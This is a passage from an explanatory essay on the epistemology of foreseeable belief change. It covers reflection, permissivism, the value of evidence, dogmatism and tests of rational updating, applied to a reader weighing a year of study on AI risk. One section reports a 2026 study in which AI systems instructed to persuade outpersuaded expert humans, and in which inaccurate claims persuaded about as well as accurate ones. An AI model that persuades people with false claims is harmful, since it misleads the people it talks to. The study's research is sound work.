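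Suppose the agnostic thinks that the university is as likely to corrupt her as to educate her. She also thinks that, as a convert, she has a 98% chance of approving of her conversion if the university educated her and a 95% chance if it corrupted her. If she learns only that she will approve, her credence that the university will educate her should rise from 50% to just under 51%. She would learn far more from finding out that she will regret her conversion. When a convert comes to reject her new view and the training that led to it, this is informative because most converts don't.

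A person who expects to convert also can't rely on a resolution to change her mind only for good reasons, which was van Fraassen's advice to people who foresee a bad influence, because after converting she will sincerely say that she kept it. Van Fraassen points out that the rules people use to manage their opinions are often vague, and he thinks this vagueness can be useful. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, is the Protestant rule of relying on scripture alone. People who read scripture very differently can all claim to follow that rule, just as an agnostic and a believer can both claim to follow the evidence.

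Her present disapproval doesn't settle the matter either. Schwenkler compares an atheist considering attending an emotional religious revival with a Christian fundamentalist taking a course in evolutionary biology. The atheist thinks that religious experience is a kind of hallucination. The fundamentalist thinks that science is ideology and that human reason is too flawed to understand the creation. Each expects the revival or course to change people's minds by something other than good evidence, and each would think the opposite after converting. The fundamentalist's distrust of the course follows from her beliefs as naturally as the atheist's distrust of the revival follows from his, yet most readers will think that she ought to give the course a chance.

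Some improvements in judgement, however, seem to be recognizable only afterwards. A medical student sees grey smudges on an X-ray, and after a year of training she sees a tumour. She couldn't have appreciated in advance what she would learn to see. Jones makes the similar point that what somebody has seen can justify her belief even if she can't justify it equally well in words, and other people may have to trust her or look for themselves.

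This is a good reason not to assume that unfamiliar standards are corrupt. The agnostic should give some probability to the idea that the professors perceive something she has missed. But people who have been deceived also feel that they suddenly see what they used to miss, so the feeling doesn't show whether she has perceived something real or been deceived. The medical student, by contrast, can find out whether trained radiologists predict biopsy results better than beginners do before she can read X-rays herself. She already accepts the biopsy as a test, so she can have excellent evidence that training improves judgement even though she can't yet see the improvement for herself.

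No test can settle whether God exists in the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. Van Fraassen's account of scientific revolutions contains a partial substitute for such a test. Before a new theory can replace an old one, scientists who accept the new theory must be able to use it to explain how the old one could have been as successful as it was despite being false. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, explains why Newton's laws work so well for objects that move slowly in weak gravity. A physicist who still believed Newton's theory could have checked the calculation behind this explanation, because it concerned successes that he already recognized.

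It would count in a convert's favour if she could explain what she got right before and why her old standards worked where they did. She may instead explain her earlier disagreement by saying that she was proud, or afraid, or had the wrong friends. This looks similar but is much less demanding. Such an explanation is available for almost any new belief, true or false, and cults readily supply one.

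### What she already knows

Schwenkler considers several policies for someone facing a conversion and rejects them as general rules. A person who always protects her present beliefs can't learn from anything that challenges them, but if she is always open to change, she forgets that false beliefs can look reasonable. Caution helps, but she may fail to keep it up, and if she tests every new claim against the beliefs it threatens, she will never accept any. Judging the method of persuasion instead of the conclusion seems more promising, but the conversion would also change her view of the method. She could set aside every belief that the conversion threatens, but she may then have too few beliefs left to judge it.

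He himself proposes that she may rely on what she knows, but not on what she merely believes. He gives the example of a man who goes home because he believes that he left the stove on. If the man knows that the stove is on, he goes home because it is on, but if it is off, he goes home only because of his belief. Similarly, somebody who knows that a claim is true can avoid an influence because it would make her lose her knowledge of a fact. Somebody who merely believes the claim can say only that the influence would change her belief, which isn't a good reason to avoid it.

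On this view, a researcher who worries that a long study of extremists will soften her opposition to them can be justified in staying away, but a conspiracy theorist who avoids newspapers for fear of changing his mind is not. The obvious objection is that the conspiracy theorist also thinks he knows the truth. Schwenkler accepts that his proposal won't tell people which position they are in. He wants to explain how it could be rational to refuse one conversion as damaging and welcome another as a chance to learn, and he doesn't think the explanation has to include a method for telling the cases apart. He also accepts, with some disappointment, that a person with a radically false view of the world may know too little to have any good reason to risk the experience that would correct it, though she might still risk it because somebody she loves has invited her.

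The agnostic doesn't know whether God exists, so she can't use Schwenkler's proposal to reject the conclusion in advance. But she may know something about methods. Schwenkler's example is a person with no idea how old the Earth is, who can study either the scientific evidence or a set of influential myths. If the myths are true, science is not as good a guide to the Earth's age as people suppose. That person can still prefer to study the science, knowing that careful study of public evidence is a good way to find out about such things. If the agnostic knows that people deprived of sleep and cut off from their friends will agree to almost anything, she can discount a conversion that depends on these conditions, even if the group would later teach her to call them spiritual discipline.

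### Oxford or Harvard

In the cases so far, one set of standards has been better than the other, even if the person can't tell which. But perhaps both can be rational. In 2000, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a case from his own life. As a graduate student at Oxford, he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction. An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, whereas the truth of a synthetic statement also depends on what the world is like. Cohen later realized that if he had gone to Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, he would have rejected it.

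The fact that a different upbringing would have produced a different belief is not always worrying. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, a paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, gives the example of people who would have believed in a flat Earth if flat-earthers had raised them. This does not undermine their belief that the Earth is round, because they can point to evidence that the flat-earthers lack or have misjudged. In Cohen's case, by contrast, intelligent people at both universities had read the same arguments.

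White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives an example of a cause that is also a reason. White believes that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps to explain his belief and also supports it, whereas "Because I went to Oxford" explains Cohen's belief without supporting it in that way.

White had earlier used such cases to argue against *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can make more than one opinion rational. Hedden also rejects this view. Schoenfield (2014) defends it in *Permission to Believe* and recounts two of White's arguments. In one, a person can either study the evidence about a claim or swallow one of two pills at random. One pill will make her believe the claim and the other will make her deny it. If both opinions are rational, she seems to have no reason to prefer studying, although studying is obviously the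 better way to find out the truth.

The other argument applies the reflection principle to Cohen's example. A student who is agnostic about the analytic/synthetic distinction knows that Oxford would lead her to accept it and Harvard would lead her to reject it, rationally in both cases and on the same evidence. She then learns that Oxford has accepted her and Harvard has not. She now knows what she will rationally believe in a few years, so it seems that she should believe it now. But it would be crazy to change her mind about a philosophical question because of an admissions decision. White concludes that the two opinions can't both be rational. On his view, the students of at least one university misjudge the evidence, and unless she knows which, she has no reason to adopt the opinion held at the university that admitted her.

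Schoenfield agrees that the letter should not change her mind but thinks the fault lies with the reflection principle. In her version of permissivism, people with the same evidence can rationally disagree because they weigh it by different *epistemic standards*. Part of having a set of standards is thinking that they lead to the truth. A person can therefore regard somebody else's standards as equally rational and still think she is more likely to be right if she uses her own, so she will refuse the random pill, even one that would give her a different set of rational standards.

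Schoenfield replaces the principle with what she calls Permissive Reflection. If a person knows she will rationally hold an opinion later, without having lost information, she should adopt it now, provided she will still have the same standards. The student expects Oxford to change her standards, so the rule does not apply. Likewise, an atheist does not have to believe in miracles just because the local priest knows the Bible much better than she does. The atheist thinks she may be more likely to reach the truth with her own standards and less information than by deferring to him.

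White and Schoenfield disagree about what the student should think after she graduates. If at most one of the two opinions is rational, she should worry that hers is mistaken. Schoenfield thinks learning where a belief came from should lower a person's confidence only if it gives her reason to suspect that the belief is *irrational*. So someone who learns that she believes in God because of the community she grew up in may keep her belief if the community gave her rational standards.

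Under a stricter test, she would have to give up her belief if, setting aside her reasoning about God, she should have expected a significant chance of ending up with a *false* one. Schoenfield rejects this test because nobody could pass it on a question where two opinions are rational. She imagines a perfectly rational man who thinks about God alone in a cave, with no community to influence him. If he knows that the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, he can't say beforehand that the opinion he reaches will probably be true. The stricter test would require him to give that opinion up, which would mean that the evidence never permits both belief and disbelief on any question.

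She is less confident about Cohen's own case. Beliefs that people acquire as children shape the rest of what they think, so the two probably fit together. A belief they pick up at graduate school may conflict with standards they already had, without their noticing, and could therefore be irrational. This makes adult conversions more doubtful than inherited faith, but only on grounds of consistency, since a childhood belief can fit with a person's other beliefs and still be false.

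Schoenfield grants that nobody can justify her most basic standards without using them, but replies that this is true of White too. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that her appeal to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness. For example, if a coin toss sends each of a hundred students to Oxford or Harvard, about half of them will graduate with a false belief about the distinction. Each student can defend her view by the standards she learned. White's opponents can say that each student is rational to hold her view, but not that the coin made her likely to be right.

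Before the student leaves home, however, White and Schoenfield give her the same advice about deferring to the belief she foresees. If Oxford would merely move her from one rational set of standards to another, the move gives her no evidence about whether the distinction exists. She should defer only to whatever she would learn there that counts as evidence by her current standards.

The reader can divide her own expected change of mind in the same way. Suppose she now gives little weight to arguments about events with no precedent, and a year of studying AI risk will teach her to give them a great deal. To estimate how much of her rise from 5% to 50% will come from new information, she could ask a friend who started with her views, has read the same books, and still weighs such arguments as she does now. Suppose he has ended up at 15%. Assuming that study will bring her to 50%, she should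 now be at 15% if the new standards are merely different from hers, and at 50% if they are better and she will apply them correctly. If she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, she should be at 32.5%. She should be closer to 15% if the people who use the new standards have no record of success that she could check by her old ones.

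## Whether to study an argument one expects to find convincing

The reader still has to decide whether to spend the year studying, whatever credence she settles on tonight. The patient in the earlier example should keep her credence at 40% until her blood test, but she has a very good reason to take the test. Someone who expects a reading list to mislead her can likewise disregard the belief it would give her and still wonder whether to read it.

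### The value of free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose the patient can pay £50 for a treatment that saves her £100 in lost wages if she is ill and does nothing if she isn't. At a 40% probability of being ill, the treatment is worth £40 to her, so without a test she turns it down. Now suppose she can take the blood test first for free. A positive result, which has a 0.4 chance, would raise her probability of being ill to 70%. The treatment would then be worth £70, so she would buy it and gain £20 on average. A negative result would lower the probability to 20%, and she would turn the treatment down. The test is therefore worth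 0.4 × £20, or £8, before she takes it. If the treatment cost only £10, she would buy it whatever the result, so the test would neither help nor harm her.

The proof generalizes this example. The expected value of an option today is the average of its expected values after each possible result, weighted by the chances of those results. If she chooses today, she must pick one option and accept its average. If she waits, she can pick the best option for each result separately, and the average of those best values can't be lower than the average for any single option. In symbols,

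the sum over e of P(e) × max_A U(A | e) ≥ max_A of the sum over e of P(e) × U(A | e)

where e is a possible result, A is an option, and U(A | e) is the expected value of A given e.

She can also expect the test to bring her closer to the truth, although she can't expect it to make her more confident that she is ill. Her credence in the true answer is now 40% if she is ill and 60% if she isn't, so its expected value is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. The test raises that expected value to 64%. *The principle of predicted improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this kind of gain, and a commenter on the post derives it from Good's theorem by treating accuracy as the payoff.

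All of this assumes that she will conditionalize on the evidence and then choose the option that looks best. Suppose instead that she is a hypochondriac who will end up 70% confident that she is ill, whatever the result. She will then always buy the £50 treatment, although she currently values it at only £40. The free test would cost her £10 on average, so she would do better to leave the laboratory's letter unopened.

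The reader has a similar problem with the £30 precaution that would save her £100 if AI risk is real. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it is, so she won't buy the precaution now. Suppose studying the argument has a 90% chance of convincing her if the risk is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. She would then buy the precaution in 615 of every 1,000 situations like hers, and each purchase would save her only £7.30 on average. Studying would therefore lose her about £14 on average. If the 60% were 10%, it would gain her 30p. For this decision, studying is worthwhile only if the chance that it will convince her when the risk isn't real is below about 11%.

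She can read the books and still avoid the loss by arranging now that she will buy nothing based on her new opinion until somebody else has checked it.

Philosophers have found other limits to the theorem. Graves showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that it still holds when the evidence is uncertain, such as a glimpse of the letter in bad light. But according to *Can free evidence be bad?*, it doesn't hold for people without exact credences, at least on the plausible theories of how such people should decide. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and goes through the proof's assumptions. In some apparent exceptions, the evidence isn't really free. For example, reading the last page of a detective story is easy but spoils the story. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the common view that every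 exception has a hidden drawback of this kind.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational if and only if it does this. Their advice fits the reader's case. If a year of study would convince her that AI risk is real whether or not it is, then studying will not make her decision to buy the precaution depend on whether the risk is real.

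### Studies that can have only one result

Someone else may have designed the course of study to convince her. In 1996, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked when an investigator can plan an experiment that is certain to push a conditionalizer's credence in a chosen direction. They called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion", which is also the title of one of their two papers on it. The other, "When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion", sets out conditions under which it can't happen.

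In the simplest case, if some possible results would raise a person's credence in a claim, at least one other must lower it. A result raises her credence only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The probabilities of all the possible results add up to 1 whether the claim is true or false, so if some are higher when it is true, at least one other must be lower.

An investigator who controls when the experiment stops might seem able to get around this. Suppose a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and an observer thinks these equally likely. The investigator wants her to believe that the coin favours heads. He will stop as soon as heads are ahead, and after three tosses at the latest. In every 18 runs of this experiment, she should expect results like these:

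| How the run ends | Runs out of 18 | Her credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads one ahead | 11 | 67% |
| Tails one ahead | 4 | 33% |
| Three tails | 3 | 11% |

Her average credence at the end is still 50%. The investigator has made a rise more likely than a fall, but only by making the falls larger.

There is an exception for people who reject countable additivity, though it cannot arise from a finite reading list. Countable additivity says that when the possibilities on an infinite list exclude one another, the chance that one of them is true is the sum of their separate chances. Without this rule, a woman could think herself equally likely to draw any whole number. Suppose she draws two numbers and, before looking, is 50% confident that the second is larger. She then looks at the first. Whatever it is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are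 larger, so she becomes certain that the second is larger.

If she is nevertheless sure that her course of study will raise her credence, there are three possible explanations. First, the organizers may have chosen the ten most persuasive essays out of a hundred, and she may be about to treat them as a fair sample. If she allowed for that selection, reading them would no longer be sure to raise her credence. Second, she may be about to misjudge what she reads. Third, her credence may already be too low. For example, nearly everyone who studies the evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun comes to accept it, without being tricked. Someone new to astronomy who knew this and trusted the methods of study should accept the conclusion before opening a textbook.

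### Knowing that the argument is wrong

A person who suspects that the material will mislead her might refuse to look at it. Saul Kripke gave an argument for this policy. Gilbert Harman published it in 1973, and philosophers now call it the *dogmatism paradox*. Suppose I know that a claim is true. Then any evidence against it must be misleading, since it points towards something false. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So I should disregard all evidence against anything I know, including evidence I haven't seen yet.

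Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Someone may know a claim today, but once strong evidence against it arrives she may no longer know it, and then she no longer knows that the evidence is misleading. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure of a claim may reasonably predict that any evidence against it will be misleading. But if she then learns something that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true, conditionalizing lowers her credence to 9%, and her earlier prediction does not entitle her to stay at 99%. Harman's reply explains why she can't ignore evidence she already has, but not why she should look for such evidence while she still knows the claim.

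Fantl (2018), in *The limitations of the open mind*, accepts the dogmatist's conclusion. He defends it in three steps, which he restates in a *Précis* of the book (2024). First, a person can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even when every step of an argument against it seems compelling and she can find no flaw. Most people are in this position with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, yet they still know that things move. Second, if she knows a fact that is a decisive reason to do something, she should do it. If she knows that a glass contains petrol, for example, she shouldn't drink it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion. Fantl means this to apply to disputes about vaccines, global warming, the existence of God and who shot President Kennedy.

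On Fantl's strict definition, a person is open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to lower her confidence after she has spent time on it, found every step compelling and failed to find the flaw. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, suggests that a better conception might count someone as open-minded if she hasn't decided what she would do in that situation but is willing to keep thinking. Fantl compares her to a man who is asked whether he would rob a bank with an unarmed guard and an open vault, and whose answer, that it would depend on how many customers were there, shows that he is willing to rob a bank.

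On this definition, studying an argument does not require an open mind. Fantl allows that a closed-minded person may have good reasons to read it, such as wanting to understand a friend or change the friend's mind. He thinks this is hard to do well, because such a person is likely either to hide her attitude or to sound condescending. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick (2024) is more hopeful, and argues that people who care about what their community knows have good reason to engage with at least some of those who spread harmful falsehoods.

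Fantl's argument doesn't justify the reader in skipping her year of study, because she gives AI risk a credence of 5%, and someone with that much credence in a claim would hardly say she knows it is false. If she wants to refuse, she needs a defence that does not assume she is right.

### Knowing that one is easily convinced

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offers a defence of that kind in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to those, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of what had convinced him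 had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

Alexander notes that if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). The essay is useful because he found a way to measure his own gullibility. If five theories contradict one another and all of them convince him, at least four of them are false. The reader had to guess at her 60% chance of being convinced by mistake. She could get a better estimate by reading the best defenders of several incompatible views on a subject she knows equally little about, and counting how many convince her.

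He applies his policy only in fields that he knows little about and that are full of deceptive arguments, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. But he thinks most people would be right to apply it much more widely, because politicians, salesmen and romantic partners could otherwise talk them into anything. He suspects that some clever people go badly wrong because no argument has ever fooled them badly enough to make them cautious. His examples include the engineers who are surprisingly common among terrorists, though he is speculating about their motives and offers no test of the idea.

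One objection is that the same policy would protect any error. Alexander remarks that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird, and people brought up there could refuse to listen to astronomers for the same reasons he gives. He also concedes that people who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong. Fantl would answer that his permission covers only people who really know. But he grants, as Schwenkler does, that a person must still work out whether she knows.

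The seriousness of the objection depends on how well people judge what they read. Suppose 100 people each feel sure about some controversial claim, and 70 of them are right. If they all refuse to study the other side, 30 stay wrong. Suppose instead that they all study it, and it converts nine-tenths of those who were wrong but also a fifth of those who were right. Then 3 people stay wrong and 14 become wrong, for a total of 17. If the other side's case is persuasive enough to convert half of those who were right, 38 people end up wrong, and the group would have done better to refuse.

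The advantage of Alexander's policy over plain stubbornness is that he defers to the experts instead of returning to his own first opinion, which is why he gave up Velikovsky. But the policy works only where there is an expert consensus and the experts have earned their reputation by something other than persuading people.

### The feeling that everything is clear

People also need to know when an argument is persuading them by something other than its merits. Nguyen points out in *The seductions of clarity* that nobody has time to investigate anything completely, so we need a rough signal that we have thought enough about a subject. He suggests that we often use the feeling of clarity. We keep investigating when something confuses us and stop when it seems clear. Anyone who can make a set of ideas feel clear can therefore get us to stop before we find what is wrong with them.

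His first warning sign is ease. People are more likely to accept a statement that is familiar or printed in a legible typeface. Relying on ease can be reasonable, because it often comes from experience, and it is a good guide where most of the statements a person meets are true. But repetition alone can make a slogan feel just as easy to accept.

A second sign is a sudden feeling that everything makes sense, followed by pleasure in being able to explain whatever comes up. Real understanding produces these feelings too, but someone who doesn't care about the truth can produce them more easily. He can adjust his system to make it satisfying, while an honest inquirer has to fit the facts. Nguyen quotes a believer in a flat Earth who said that life and the universe had become "more manageable".

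Other signs concern how a system deals with disagreement. In what Nguyen calls an *echo chamber*, members still hear outsiders but have learned not to trust them, often because a conspiracy theory explains why outsiders disagree. Members can then take criticism as further confirmation of their beliefs. The danger is greatest in subjects without what he calls a litmus test. Engineers with a bad theory will find out when their bridges collapse, but a bad theory of morality or of a complicated social process may never fail so obviously.

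Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. It can't separate good arguments from bad ones by itself, since a true theory may also be simple, satisfying and widely applicable, and its critics may sometimes be corrupt. These features are better treated as reasons to keep investigating. He gives the same warning about numbers, which can make a messy subject feel settled. The reader should remember this when she calculates that her credence ought to be 7.3%, because her arithmetic, though clear, relies on unclear guesses.

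### Studying with a persuasive machine

The reader may well do part of her studying with an AI system. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive such systems can be when instructed to persuade. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

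| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though this improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect in the same experiment was still 4.1 points larger. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers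 raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that factual richness mattered more than tailoring messages to the listener in large earlier studies, although another study found tailored messages more persuasive.

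More worrying for a student, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied. These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare arguments for true and false conclusions, so their results can't be used to estimate how likely the reader is to be convinced by mistake. But they suggest that an AI arguing for something false could be nearly as convincing as one arguing for something true.

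The effects had also faded when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation with a stranger's chatbot is a poor model of a year's reading, in which the reader would return to the subject every week and could ask the system for objections. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

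### Safeguards and what they detect

If the reader decides to study, she can make at least some kinds of error easier to detect by writing down, before the year begins, what would lower her credence in AI risk and by how much. For example, she might plan to drop from 5% to 2% if the main argument turns out to need a premise that its defenders can't support. An honest study that could raise her credence must also be able to lower it, so if she can't think of anything to write, something is wrong with the plan or with her understanding of it. The list will also help her notice whether the view's defenders have an answer to every objection. Suppose she later finds that the premise has no support, but by then she thinks this doesn't matter. She may have learned why it doesn't, or she may have started to excuse the argument's failures. Without the list, she might not have noticed that she had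 changed her standard.

Reading the best critics as much as the advocates will supply any strong objections the organizers left out. It can also expose the problem Alexander had with Velikovsky. If the reader's credence rises after every advocate and falls after every critic, it depends on the writers' skill. Equal reading won't reliably give her the right answer, since a course that gave equal time to flat-earthers would make their case look better than it is. With an AI system, she can ask for both sides at the same length, read them slowly, and look up a sample of the factual claims on each side. The participants in the persuasion experiments had little chance to do this, and they could not tell which claims were false from how the conversation felt.

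A perfect conditionalizer would not need a fixed stopping point. In the coin experiment, a single head should bring the observer to 67% whether or not the investigator had planned to stop there. But an ordinary student's confidence also drifts with tiredness and mood. If she stops on the day when everything seems clear, her confidence is likely to be at a high point, and Nguyen's account explains why that day would feel like the natural time to stop. If she fixes a date in advance, she can notice when she wants to finish early because she is convinced, or carry on because she isn't. She could also reassess her confidence on a second date some months later. If it has mostly gone by then although she still remembers the arguments, something other than the arguments probably persuaded her during the year.

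These precautions won't help much if her judgement has changed in a way she can't see. To detect that, she needs an outsider, who should have had no part in choosing the reading but need not start from her opinion. The simplest form of the proof that no experiment can have a foregone conclusion works for an onlooker with any starting credence, provided he agrees with the investigator about how probable each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The two of them can therefore try to agree beforehand on how much various findings would count, then compare how far the year's evidence moves each of them. To go from 5% to 50%, she must multiply her odds by 19. Suppose he starts at 20% and the same evidence takes him to 33%. He has only doubled his odds, and doubling hers would have taken her to 9.5%. One of them has misjudged something, and they can go back through the evidence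 together to find where she moved and he didn't.

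## Limits on predictable changes of mind and tests for them

An outsider who hasn't seen a person's evidence can still find a fault in a record of her credences, because the reflection principle limits how the credences of someone who obeys it can change. But some changes that the person can predict are harmless.

### Direction and average size

Suppose a woman is 99% sure that a candidate won yesterday's election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. She is also 99% sure that her credence is about to rise, so it may seem that she should raise it now. But the likely change is a rise of one point, and the unlikely one is a fall of 99 points. On average they cancel out:

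0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

Her expected later credence is still 99%, as the averaging rule requires. The credence of someone who obeys reflection is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. She can therefore predict the direction of her next change of mind without breaking the rule.

This woman expects to move towards what she already believes. That is normal, since someone who thinks a claim is true should usually expect the evidence to favour it. The AI researcher Katja Grace gives an example of someone who expects to move away from what she believes. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is therefore 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%.

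She has an 80% chance of passing the first mile without seeing a sign, and her credence that she will die will then rise to 10%. She has a 20% chance of seeing the sign, and her credence will then fall to zero. The weighted average is still 8%. So she expects to become more worried about dying, even though she also expects to survive.

This happens because she will find out whether there is a waterfall before she finds out how big it is. Grace's other example is a car journey that has a 10% chance of being cancelled before it starts at three o'clock. The traveller's credence that she will have an accident today should rise gradually as three o'clock approaches, then fall gradually during the drive as the remaining distance shrinks.

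Such a rise is limited. The missing sign can raise the confidence of the woman in the boat from 8% to 10% at most. If her confidence is 50% after the first mile, either she has learned something else or her 8% did not reflect what she believed about waterfalls.

### How large a rise to expect

The averaging rule also limits the chance of a large rise. Let p be a person's credence now, and let q be the chance that it will grow at least x-fold, to xp or more. In all other cases her credence can't fall below zero, so her expected later credence is at least q × xp. Since that expected credence must equal p,

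q × xp ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x.

The bound covers growth at any time, not only by a fixed date. If she froze her credence when it first reached xp, the frozen credence would also have to average p, so the same calculation applies.

Someone with a credence of 1% in a claim should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, and a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim has a credence of 1% in its negation, so she should see at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 90%.

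The reader puts AI risk at 5%, so the chance of her reaching 50% should be no more than 10%. Her earlier figures implied a 61.5% chance that she would be convinced, about six times the limit. She can't combine those figures with complete trust in the year of study, whatever is on her reading list.

The bound also makes constant wavering unlikely. If a person's credence in a claim is 20%, the chance that it will rise to 30% is at most 20/30, or 2/3. To return to 20%, her credence that the claim is false must rise from 70% to 80%, which has a chance of at most 70/80, or 7/8. One full swing therefore has a chance of at most 2/3 × 7/8, or 7/12, and ten in a row have a chance of at most (7/12)^10, about half a percent. Someone who expects to alternate between these two credences all year doesn't expect to respond to evidence properly.

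### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Real people's credences rarely swing between two fixed levels. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) propose a test for any series of credences in a yes-or-no claim. The test is based on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

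They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is greatest at a credence of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who conditionalizes on true evidence, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

In the simplest example, before a woman watches two tosses of a fair coin, her credence that both will land heads is 25%.

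| Tosses | Her credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 3/16. Her initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16, and her final uncertainty is zero.

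The two are equal in general because of a piece of algebra. If a credence goes from a to b in one step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(a − b)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b).

When b equals a on average, the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a credence moves back towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so the test detects people who move back towards 50% too often or too rarely. The test can't detect an error in a step that starts at exactly 50%, because 2a − 1 is then zero.

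Augenblick and Rabin also imagine Abigail, whose credence that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her movement is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.21. Her uncertainty rises slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246, so she has changed her mind a good deal without becoming any surer. If the Republicans then win, the final jump to 100% brings her total movement to 0.52, which is 2.3 times her initial uncertainty.

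This is only weak evidence against Abigail. Since movement can't be negative and must average 0.228, it can reach 2.3 times that average in up to 43% of cases. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series that starts at 50% and ends in certainty has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Reaching that total takes more than ten full swings between 0% and 50%.

A single series of beliefs can never prove that a person's beliefs move too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe on one of the many days before the vote, and an observer starts out 50% confident that he will win. If the gaffe never comes, her credence might climb to 100% in 50 steps of one point each. Her movement would be only 50 × 0.01², or 0.005, but she has done nothing wrong, because her credence would have made one large drop if he had made a gaffe.

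### What forecasters' records show

The test is much stronger when it combines many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to three data sets, dividing total movement by the total reduction in uncertainty. Conditionalization predicts a ratio of 1.

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| An algorithm giving the chance that a baseball team will win | 11,753 | 0.93 |
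| Prices on the betting market Betfair during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Careless typing is unlikely to explain this, because their reported figures would have had to be off by about 13 points when their real credence was 50%. Some people also seem more prone to excess movement than others. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. On Betfair, the ratio fell to 1.01 when the researchers left out very small bets.

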